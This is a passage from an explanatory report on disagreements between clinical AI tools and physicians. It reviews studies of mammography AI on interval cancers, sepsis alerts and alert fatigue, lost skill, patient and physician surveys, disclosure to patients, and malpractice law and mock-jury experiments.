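Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) ran the AI product Transpara on the earlier scans of 46 interval cancers from Norway (*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*). Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) did the same for 18 interval cancers at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, where radiologists already used an older version of Transpara (*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*).

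| | Interval cancers | AI marked the cancer | AI marked another spot | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 46 | 16 | 11 | 19 |
| Johns Hopkins | 18 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

In most of these cases, deferring to the AI would not have led the radiologist to the cancer. In one Norwegian case, the radiologists missed an obvious mass in a 57-year-old woman, and the software marked a different spot. A radiologist who checked that spot, found normal tissue and correctly dismissed the mark would still have missed the cancer.

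A correct mark might not have helped either. Three Norwegian radiologists reviewed the scans, knowing where each cancer was later found. They saw obvious signs in eight cases and subtle ones in ten, and the software had correctly marked ten of those 18. Moshina and colleagues therefore estimate that AI could have brought forward about 20% of the diagnoses, rather than the 35% that it marked. In one case, the software gave a 63-year-old woman's scan the highest risk score and marked the spot where doctors found a tumour two years later. Even knowing where the tumour was found, the reviewers saw nothing there that justified a recall, so a radiologist who overrode this correct mark would not have been careless.

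The Johns Hopkins figures come closest to a count of wrong overrides in practice, because the radiologists there had the AI's output when they decided. The software marked 175 of the 205 cancers in 24,427 screening scans. The radiologists recalled the women in 172 of those 175 cases and missed the other three. They also found 15 cancers that the software hadn't marked. The software gave 39% of all scans an intermediate or elevated score, but only 2% of those scans had a cancer. The radiologists had to dismiss most of these scores to avoid recalling more than a third of the women.

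Three is probably too low, because half of the 18 missed cancers were found only because the women were at high risk and had an extra MRI scan, which most women don't have. The 172 cancers are also not evidence that the radiologists followed the AI, since they would have found many of them anyway. The same team had earlier found no significant improvement in cancer detection after the hospital introduced the software.

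Ambinder and colleagues also found a good reason to discount some flags. Among women with elevated scores, cancer was present in 13.6% of those with no history of breast surgery or biopsy markers and about 5% of those with either, whose scars and metal clips can look suspicious. A radiologist who knows the woman's history can allow for this.

### Flags that look better in hindsight

A study that starts from known cancers can show how many an algorithm would have flagged, but it can easily overlook how often the algorithm flags women without cancer. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined 119 interval cancers from Switzerland. The AI system ProFound gave 30 of the earlier scans (25%) a score of at least 50 out of 100. It also scored 13.4% of women without cancer that high, so a high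 score had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

For 82 of the 119 cancers, radiologists who reviewed the earlier scan still saw no reason for further tests. The AI gave a high score to 13.4% of these scans, the same share as among women without cancer. High scores at that threshold were therefore no more common than chance would produce, although Subelack and colleagues take them as a sign that AI can detect risk where radiologists see nothing. The AI did better on the 37 scans where the reviewers did see something, and gave 19 of them a high score.

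The radiologists had discussed 17 of the 30 high-scoring scans at a conference during the original screening. In ten cases they did further tests, which didn't find the cancer.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 454 women in Seoul who had survived cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. From the mammograms alone, the AI and the radiologists both detected 205 of the new cancers and both missed 145. Only the AI detected 66, and only the radiologists detected 38. In 81 women, the AI had marked the site of the new cancer on earlier mammograms, a median of 13 months before diagnosis.

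The AI did better on these numbers, but everyone in that group had cancer. In a comparison group of 454 women without cancer, the AI raised 28 false flags, and radiologists had read 25 of those scans as normal. At most about 1% of survivors develop a cancer in the other breast each year. If 100 of 10,000 scans showed such a cancer, the AI would correctly contradict a normal reading about 15 times and wrongly contradict one about 545 times, so roughly one contradicting flag in 38 would be right. A survivor's higher risk may still make an ultrasound worthwhile at those odds, but finding the 66 extra cancers would also mean following up many false flags.

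### Disagreements settled by biopsy

The outcome is known for both kinds of disagreement only if every patient has the definitive test. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (Han, Yun and colleagues, 2025) covers 194 suspicious breast lesions that doctors at a Korean clinic had biopsied or removed. The radiologists had graded each lesion without AI, and the researchers then ran the software.

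In 16 cases the radiologists' suspicion was low but the AI's score was high, and seven of these lesions (44%) were malignant, compared with ten of the other 60 lesions with low suspicion (17%). In 41 cases the radiologists were more suspicious but the AI's score was low, and eight of these lesions (20%) were malignant. When suspicion and score were both high, 82% of the lesions were malignant.

Both high and low AI scores were informative. But a low score was a poor reason to cancel a biopsy, since one in five low-scoring lesions was malignant and radiologists generally recommend a biopsy when the risk exceeds 2%. The groups are small, and the plausible range for the seven in 16 is about 23% to 67%. The study also covers only lesions that had already worried a radiologist, so it can't show how often the AI is right when the radiologist sees nothing.

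### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is harder to study than cancer because no biopsy confirms it and treatment can't wait. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors patients' records and asks the clinician to enter whether the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two years at five hospitals, the system raised alerts in 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians entered an answer for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

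In the hospitals' records, 5,388 of the 10,644 patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed (51%) met the criteria for sepsis, as did roughly 2,200 of the 17,600 whose alerts they dismissed (about one in eight). By this measure the dismissals were usually right, and always deferring to the alerts would have meant treating many thousands of patients for a condition they didn't have. But of the patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians either confirmed or dismissed, 29% had theirs dismissed. Some of them may have developed sepsis only afterwards, so the dismissal would have been correct at the time. Experts also disagree about how to identify sepsis from records.

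When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis received an order for antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or gave no verdict. The alert can't be credited with all of that difference, because the patients differed too. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on septic patients who were younger, lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways, and these patients might well have waited longer for antibiotics even without an alert.

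An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an alert makes no difference to treatment. Patients with obvious sepsis get antibiotics after one hour and those with subtle sepsis after four. Clinicians confirm the alert for 90 of 100 obvious cases and 30 of 100 subtle ones. The average wait is then 1.75 hours after a confirmed alert and about 3.6 hours after a dismissed one, a gap of nearly two hours that the alert did not cause. The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, which should remove some of this distortion, but they couldn't adjust for a clinician's impression that a patient looked ill.

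Comparisons of hospitals or periods with and without alerts avoid this problem. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system, with a plausible range of 9% to 29%. If 16 of 100 patients would otherwise have died, about 13 would die with the alerts. This is a good reason for a hospital to consider installing an alert system, but it doesn't show whether a physician should follow the alert for a particular patient. The benefit may come mostly from patients who physicians also thought were septic and treated sooner because of the alert.

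Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS. The physicians said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Several clinicians mentioned what they could see at the bedside, and one remarked that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some wanted trial evidence. Others said they would need to see patients who turned out to have sepsis after their alerts had been dismissed. A hospital could show them such cases from its own records.

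### Alert fatigue

A physician who ignores an alert hasn't necessarily disagreed with it. They may have stopped responding because alerts are frequent and mostly false, a tendency called alert fatigue. Henry and colleagues note that in most systems, either clinicians respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic sepsis model in 2023. If a hospital counts the other 87% as overrides, it will record many disagreements that never happened.

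Ignoring alerts saves time and is usually harmless if nearly all of them are false, but physicians may stop distinguishing the good alerts from the bad. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when there had been many in the previous 24 hours. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts on septic patients in the evening and at night, even after the researchers adjusted for symptoms. The hour doesn't make an alert less reliable, so workload is a more likely explanation than judgement.

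Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts on a patient for some hours. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an eight-hour mute would have cut the number of alerts substantially, but the share that were correct would still have been low. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that muting the second version of Epic's model can also suppress correct alerts. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early in their stay, and if a false alarm mutes the system, the correct alert a few hours later never appears. With muting, the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

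This means a physician can infer almost nothing from the absence of an alert in a muted system. An alert can also be weak evidence if it comes after the physician has acted. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the original Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to recognise physicians' suspicion, much as a chatbot echoes a diagnosis that the physician has typed in.

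TREWS shows that clinicians don't inevitably stop responding to alerts. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues held their interviews, the system raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so that clinicians could check the alert against the patient's condition. This delayed the alerts but made them easier to judge.

### Whether physicians keep the skill to disagree

A physician's disagreement with a system is useful evidence only while the physician can still diagnose without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure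 was 22.4% for patients they examined without AI.

The drop of six percentage points has a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so the patients may have differed, or the endoscopists may have been busier. The endoscopists may also have grown used to waiting for the AI's highlight and looked less carefully on days without it. That would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill, and they might reverse it quickly, but the effect on patients examined on those days would be the same.

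If the effect is real, an AI flag on a stretch of bowel that the endoscopist considers clear deserves more weight than it did before. Suppose an endoscopist used to notice 80% of adenomas and now notices 63%, a fall in the same proportion. The share missed has risen from 20% to 37%, so a stretch the endoscopist considers clear is now nearly twice as likely to contain an adenoma. The endoscopist is also less likely to catch adenomas that the AI misses.

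Other evidence on lost skill is thinner. Some clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues feared that their peers would stop assessing patients and let the tool decide, and one claimed to have seen this happen. Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds lasted only one session, too short to reveal a gradual loss. Newer physicians may never acquire the skill. Ménard and Bramstedt (2026), in *AI Errors and Human Complacency*, cite a study in which 148 final-year British medical students identified a median of only 61% of a language model's errors in written cases. The result raises concern about training but doesn't show that AI caused the weakness.

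### Single incidents

Many reports of individual patients describe only the software's error, not how a disagreement with the physician went wrong. Ménard and Bramstedt cite a report in which software wrongly flagged bleeding inside the skull on two patients' scans after head surgery. They describe no harm to either patient. A radiologist who knows about the surgery has an obvious reason to doubt such a flag, while one who defers to the software might order another scan. Ménard and Bramstedt warn that false flags can lead to needless scans and anxiety, but they don't describe a case in which a physician injured a patient by following one.

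The three missed cancers at Johns Hopkins are better documented examples of wrong overrides. In each case, the software marked the cancer, the radiologist didn't recall the woman, and doctors diagnosed the cancer within a year. But Ambinder and colleagues only count these cases and don't explain why the radiologists dismissed the marks. The software also marked so many scans that one or more of these marks may have been in the right place by chance.

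Wrong overrides are probably harder to find in ordinary records than false flags that physicians followed. Following a false flag leads to a scan or biopsy that finds nothing, while rejecting a correct one leads to what looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, perhaps recorded months later at another hospital. Ambinder and colleagues found their three cases only because they reviewed the AI's marks for every woman later diagnosed with cancer.

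## What physicians and patients say should happen

Researchers have asked physicians, students and patients whose answer should prevail when an algorithm and a physician disagree. Most people choose the physician, but the share depends heavily on the wording of the question.

### Whose answer people say they would follow

*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 844 students in Munich in October 2019, during their first days of medical school. The students rated three statements about what should happen when a physician and a "well-tested and accurate AI algorithm" differ on a treatment decision, and could agree with more than one. Of the 833 who answered, 82.5% agreed with following the physician, 8.4% with following the algorithm, and about 30% with letting the patient choose. The question described the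 algorithm as accurate but gave no information about the physician's accuracy, so the students couldn't compare the two.

In August and September 2022, Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado asked physicians at a large São Paulo hospital what to do when an AI and a physician disagree, both if the two are equally accurate and if the AI is more accurate (*Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 2024). Two other surveys asked simpler versions of the question. *Opinion research among Russian Physicians on the application of technologies* (2023) reports one with about 300 respondents. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (2021) reports the other, in which 229 patients were asked whose diagnosis should count.

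| Who answered | Follow the physician | Follow the AI | Other main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich students | 82.5% | 8.4% | Patient chooses, 30.5% |
| Russian physicians | 86% | 4% | Patient chooses, 10% |
| Patients | 66.8% | 2.6% | Undecided, 24.5% |
| São Paulo physicians, equal accuracy | 44.4% | 0.6% | Third opinion, 53.1% |
| São Paulo physicians, AI more accurate | 18.1% | 11.3% | Third opinion, 67.5% |

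Only 2.4% of the São Paulo physicians agreed to take part, so their answers may not represent the hospital, let alone the profession. The change between the two questions is more informative than either set of percentages, because the same people answered both. When the AI was more accurate, most physicians no longer wanted to follow the physician, but few were willing to follow the AI, and they preferred to ask someone else. A third opinion was an easy answer to choose because the question included no information about its cost or how long it would take. Asking a second physician can also lead to fewer correct diagnoses than deferring to the system, as an earlier example showed.

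These surveys predate the widespread use of chatbots, but respondents in more recent ones also favour physicians. In *Exploring Filipino Medical Students’ Attitudes and Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 17 of 20 students put the doctor's opinion first and none put the AI's first. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), 62.8% of 524 American adults had the most trust in a physician who diagnoses a complex case without AI, and another 26.7% preferred a physician who decides first and then consults AI. That question was about ways of working rather than disagreements, but the answers suggest that the preference for physicians has persisted since 2019.

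Hardly anyone says they would take an AI's word over a physician's, but most people would accept a minor procedure on an AI's recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics* (2020) describes a survey about suspicious moles. If the physician and the algorithm were equally accurate, 89% of respondents would have a mole biopsied or removed when only the physician thought it necessary, and 85% when only the algorithm did. If the algorithm was more accurate, the figures were 80% and 91%. A needless biopsy leaves a small scar and a missed melanoma can kill, so respondents were in effect applying a low action threshold.

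### How clinicians use an output that contradicts them

Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*. Twenty-five had used AI tools on skin images. Some treated the output as one small piece of information, weighed alongside the patient's history and the feel of the lesion. Others compared it to a colleague's view but disagreed about how good the colleague was. One general practitioner called it "swarm intelligence", while a dermatologist thought of it as "a less expert colleague, perhaps".

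Another dermatologist would handle a disagreement with AI like one with a colleague, and go with their own feeling. If the AI rated a lesion benign and the dermatologist still had doubts, they would cut it out. That is sensible for the same reason that patients accept biopsies. Relying on a feeling would be much riskier when the AI flags a lesion that looks harmless to the dermatologist. A third dermatologist said it would be good if the AI insisted on a second look in such cases, which takes almost no time.

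Many of the 30 preferred to decide first and consult the AI afterwards, mainly for reassurance. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026) also said they would rely on a system if it confirmed their judgement. A physician who relies on a system only when it confirms their judgement will make the same diagnoses as without it, but with more confidence, even when both are wrong.

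Physicians may also believe they are using a system critically without getting any benefit from it. Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, interviewed 14 physicians in Berlin who had just tested a system that predicts whether a kidney transplant patient will reject the kidney or lose it within 90 days. Most said they questioned their own assessment when the system contradicted it. Some returned to it if they couldn't make sense of the difference, and one ignored results she found "completely absurd". The system was more accurate than the physicians, but they predicted no better with its help. They rated a patient who went on to reject the kidney as higher risk than one who didn't about 64% of the time without the system and 63% with it.

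The experiments described earlier are another reason to doubt what physicians say about their own independence. The dermatologists who worked with CORA gave up about a third of their right answers when it contradicted them, which is hard to reconcile with surveys in which over 80% of respondents said they would follow the physician.

The surveys and the experiments measure somewhat different things. A survey respondent who says "follow the physician" may be picturing a good physician and a crude algorithm, or stating a view about who should have authority. In an experiment, the physician is unsure of a particular answer and has just seen a plausible alternative. Surveys can show what people would regard as legitimate, which matters to a hospital writing a rule, but a large majority in favour of physicians is not evidence that physicians are more often right.

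### How patients react to a disagreement

Patients don't seem to think less of a physician just for using AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), focus group participants generally said it wouldn't change their opinion, and some said they would take it as a sign that the physician was keeping up to date.

Patients find a disagreement more troubling. For research on diabetes care and obstetrics funded by the MPS Foundation, a patient panel reviewed six imaginary consultations in which a clinician used AI. When the clinician disagreed with the AI, panel members thought less of the clinician and felt anxious and confused. They said they wouldn't know whom to trust, and wondered why the clinician had used the AI at all if not to follow it.

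In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, Karger (2026) asked 34 German patients, in seven focus groups held in 2022 and 2023, to consider a case in which an MRI report produced with AI suggests a serious disease such as multiple sclerosis and the physician doubts it. Only one participant would have trusted the AI and accepted treatment, and only a minority trusted the physician without reservation. Most wanted a third opinion, nearly always with a physician involved. They also wanted the physician to make an independent diagnosis rather than just check that the AI's looked plausible. Most of these patients were well educated and comfortable with technology, so others may be less inclined to question the AI or the physician.

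Patients also disagree about whether the AI's output is a second opinion. Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, interviewed 24 Dutch and German patients who had an implanted defibrillator or a heart condition that might require one. Some thought AI could serve as a second opinion, and one woman who doubted that all her treatments had been necessary wanted it as a counterweight to her doctor's convictions. Another patient firmly rejected the idea because he saw the output as data, like a blood test, and thought a second opinion had to come from another person who had looked at the same data. The probability theorist would treat the output in much the same way. His objection also matters in practice, because a patient who hears that the hospital "got a second opinion" may well assume that another doctor has looked at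 the scan.

The best evidence on patients' reactions comes from a randomised experiment. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine the results of a lung cancer screening scan. In one version, a radiologist reported a 7 mm nodule, probably benign, and recommended another scan in six months. 63% chose to wait rather than have further imaging immediately. In another version, the radiologist said the same, but an AI measured the nodule at 9 mm and recommended immediate imaging. In this version, 48% chose to wait, and participants rated the radiologist 6.8 out of 10, compared with 7.5 in the first version.

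When the radiologist instead recommended more testing than the AI, the average rating did not fall. People who generally want every possible test liked this radiologist more, and those who prefer to avoid medical care liked them less. As in the skin cancer survey, people leaned towards whichever side recommended doing more. The participants weren't real patients with a nodule, and they were given no figures on how accurate the AI or the radiologist was. But the result suggests that a physician who correctly dismisses a false flag may lose some of the patient's trust, while one who orders a needless test may not. Madanay and colleagues warn that this could lead physicians to order unnecessary scans and biopsies.

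### Whether to tell the patient

Patients say they want to know the AI's result, although a physician could avoid that loss of trust by not mentioning it. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025), McGhee, Barrett and colleagues surveyed 226 patients in Alabama just before a CT or MRI scan in mid-2024. If the physician disagreed with the AI, 90.5% wanted the report to explain why, and 8.6% preferred a summary that left the AI out.

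Such figures depend on which answers a survey offers. Another question in the same survey was how the doctor should proceed after a disagreement, and in every listed answer the doctor kept the AI's result from the patient. Half the patients still chose one of these answers. The other half chose "Other", and many of them wrote that they wanted to know the result. Patients probably do want disclosure, but some will evidently accept less if disclosure isn't offered.

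Physicians broadly support disclosure in principle. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), 85.1% of 201 physicians said patients must always be told when AI is involved in their diagnosis or treatment. McGhee and colleagues write that patients at their hospital aren't told about the AI the radiology department uses, and warn that patients who find out later may lose trust.

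Some reasons for disclosure don't depend on surveys. If the algorithm's flag changes the plan, the physician can't honestly explain the plan without mentioning the flag. A woman who is told only that her scan "looks normal" will wonder why she has to stay overnight. The patient may also know something that helps settle the disagreement, such as where she had her last scan, and only she can say how much she would mind a night in hospital.

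The main risk is that the physician leaves the patient to settle the disagreement. Madanay and colleagues point out that two competing recommendations may burden patients with choosing between the physician's expertise and the AI's. Patients in the study by Maris and colleagues thought that judging an AI's reliability was the doctor's job. But presenting only one recommendation can be paternalistic when both are medically reasonable. The physician can usually avoid both problems by describing the disagreement and then making a single recommendation. If the choice depends on the patient's values, as it did for Dr Parker's patient with the small clot, the physician can present the two treatments with their risks and benefits, without asking the patient to choose between the physician and the AI.

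Telling every patient about every flag would do more harm than good. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists would have had to report a disagreement to thousands of women, nearly all of them healthy. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) recommends disclosure in proportion to how much the AI matters to the decision, including when it introduces uncertainties that a reasonable patient would consider important. By that standard, a radiologist needn't mention a mark they recognise as an obvious artefact. The physician should mention a flag that changes the next step or leaves real doubt after a second look.

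### What to say

In the head CT case, the flag raised the chance of a bleed to about one in three. The emergency physician could say to the woman:

> "The radiologist looked at your scan and didn't see any bleeding. We also use a computer program to check scans, and it marked one spot that could be a small bleed. You probably don't have a bleed, but there's about a one in three chance that you do. I'd like you to stay tonight so we can watch you and repeat the scan. Would staying be a problem for you?"

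The physician explains both readings and the remaining uncertainty but makes only one recommendation. The closing question is about the patient's circumstances, which she knows better than anyone, and doesn't ask her to judge the scan. Calling the software "a computer program" keeps her from thinking a second doctor was involved.

If the radiologist has found last year's scan with the same bright line, the physician can be briefer and more definite:

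> "The program marked a spot on your scan, but the same spot was there last year and hasn't changed. We're confident it isn't new bleeding, so you can go home. If your headache gets worse, or you start vomiting or feel unusually drowsy, come straight back."

Giving patients a reason they can understand may reduce the loss of trust that Madanay and colleagues measured, but their study didn't test this, and they call for trials of different ways to explain a disagreement. Some evidence supports keeping the explanation short. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), patients preferred the shortest of several statements disclosing that a doctor had used automated tools to write to them, although how a message was written is much less worrying than a possible bleed.

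Patients also differ in how much they want to hear. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed Belgian patients with prostate cancer. Some wanted more information so that they could take part in decisions, while others preferred to rely on their physician. The physician can start with a short explanation and ask whether the patient would like to know more. The patient may well ask how often the program is right, and Karger's participants wanted physicians to be able to answer that question. The physician should say how often the program has been right when it contradicted the hospital's radiologists, or admit to not having that figure.

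## What courts, mock juries and professional rules expect

Suppose the radiologist in the head CT case dismisses the flag, the woman goes home and the bleed turns out to be real. Her family may ask a lawyer whether the radiologist was entitled to ignore the software. A court would probably apply the ordinary law of negligence.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that she was harmed, that the physician was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which covers Romanian practice, lists the same requirements for a radiologist who works with AI. A physician who makes a wrong diagnosis is at fault only if they fell below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent physician in the circumstances.

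Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* how English courts apply this standard. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, physicians are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. The 1997 case *Bolitho* adds that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a widely shared practice can still be negligent. In American malpractice trials, expert witnesses usually tell the jury what a competent physician would have done.

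Courts also weigh the risk against the cost of avoiding it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Hand's test is nearly the same comparison as the action threshold. In the head CT case, the 32% chance of a bleed after the flag is well above the threshold, so a radiologist who sends the woman home because the normal reading is probably right fails the test. This is why a physician can be careless even when probably right. Judges don't do this arithmetic, and Berz calls the weighing a framework for judgement rather than a formula.

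The requirement to prove causation protects some physicians who override a correct flag. The patient must show that acting on the flag would probably have prevented the harm, and sometimes it wouldn't have. In the Swiss study of interval cancers, radiologists had done further tests on ten women whose scans the AI scored highly, and still didn't find the cancer.

### Blame for overriding and blame for deferring

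A physician can face a negligence claim for overriding a correct flag or for deferring to a wrong output, and has to explain why they dismissed the warning or failed to use their own judgment. Berz imagines a clinician who stops investigating because a tool has not flagged a brain tumour, and the delay causes irreversible harm. She thinks following a tool endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, is reasonable at first sight. It stops being reasonable if the physician used the tool outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it on similar patients, or if other findings contradicted it.

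Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers called this a "superhuman dilemma" in a 2025 Viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum*. Physicians are expected to know in each case whether to trust the system, and they are blamed both for following it when it is wrong and for overriding it when it is right. In a passage Bettelheim quotes, they argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They also note that people consistently see physicians as more liable than the software's vendor, the hospital or the regulator.

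The experiments support the claim that this expectation is unrealistic. The dermatologists who worked with CORA made the right choice in only about 64% of their disagreements with it, whichever side was right. But negligence law officially requires only reasonable care, not a correct choice, and a physician can take reasonable care by looking at the scan again or calling a colleague. Jurors who already know the outcome may still treat a wrong choice as proof of carelessness.

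Bettelheim's experts say there are few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the public record, and those that go to trial take years, according to researchers in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

One of the few decisions concerns a death in Alabama after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the tool's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause preserves the physician's right to override the software and helps the developer avoid blame. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says in the same article that courts around the country are concluding that companies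 that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Neither the Alabama case nor Hilbert's remark settles what happens to a physician who dismissed a correct warning.

### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have no verdicts to study, so they have asked members of the public to judge invented cases as jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In it, 652 people read a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and 682 people read one in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

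According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, the researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong. These are the results for the brain bleed.

| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
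|---|---|
| No mention of AI | about 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half its flags are false | 48.8% |

With roughly 130 jurors per version, the 23-point gap between an AI that flagged the bleed and one that missed it has a plausible range of about 11 to 34 points. The radiologist also fared about 17 points worse when the AI flagged the bleed than when there was no AI. An AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between 56% without AI and 50% with it could easily be chance.

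The pattern was similar in the lung cancer case, though jurors sided with the patient more often. They did so 78.7% of the time when the AI had flagged the cancer and 63.5% of the time when the AI had missed it, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software.

Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. That would explain why the false discovery rate had such a large effect in the bleed case. But a false discovery rate of 50% is a poor reason to dismiss a flag, because it means a flagged patient has an even chance of a bleed, far above either action threshold in the head CT example. A juror who understood this might well be stricter with a radiologist who knew the figure and did nothing. Jurors probably took the figure as a sign that the software was unreliable and didn't consider what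 it implied for the patient.

For the defence, the relevant rate is how often an algorithm's flags are right when they contradict a radiologist. Only about 3% of such flags were right for the Stockholm detector that often marked the falx, so a radiologist who looked again and dismissed one would have a strong argument. For Aidoc, 30% to 49% were right, so the radiologist would need a further reason to dismiss one, such as an old scan.

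The effect of the false omission rate is harder to interpret. When jurors learned it, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third. If the rate was low, they may have reasoned that a bleed the software missed must have been hard to see, or they may have concluded that everyone misses things.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects jurors' judgments. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) describes a case presented to 282 mock jurors. The AI correctly flagged the head CT of a 50-year-old with acute neurological symptoms, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

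Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The other half read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without AI and again after seeing the AI's flag. In the first group, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. The difference was about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33.

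The experiment can't show whether jurors were impressed by the second reading or by the radiologist having reached a conclusion before seeing the AI's, a limitation noted in the paper. The difference matters to a busy department because a radiologist could write down a first impression in seconds, while a full second reading takes longer.

Reading first without AI may also protect the physician more than the patient. In the experiment with heart sounds, participants who recorded an answer first were no more accurate than the others. A jury could still reasonably treat this practice as evidence of care, because it shows that the radiologist formed an independent view and then reconsidered it.

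Reading twice is far from a complete defence, since more than half the jurors still sided with the patient. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether it reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

### How far mock juries predict real ones

The *Nature Health* jurors read a short description and judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Real jurors see the scan, hear experts for both sides and deliberate. An expert might show them how faint the bleed was, or how many false flags the radiologist had correctly dismissed that month. Real jurors also have to consider whether the mistake caused the harm.

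The percentages therefore don't show how likely a radiologist is to lose a case. The differences between groups are more useful because participants were randomly assigned, so the way the researchers described the case probably caused those differences. It is unknown whether they would persist after a week of testimony. They could still affect physicians, because such findings can help people decide whether to settle a claim, as Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told Penn State. If lawyers expect jurors to punish a radiologist for overriding the algorithm, a hospital may pay to settle a case it would have won at trial.

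The flag was correct in every version that had one, so we need other work to learn how jurors treat physicians who follow bad advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In each, an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Legal scholars had argued that following unusual recommendations would increase physicians' liability.

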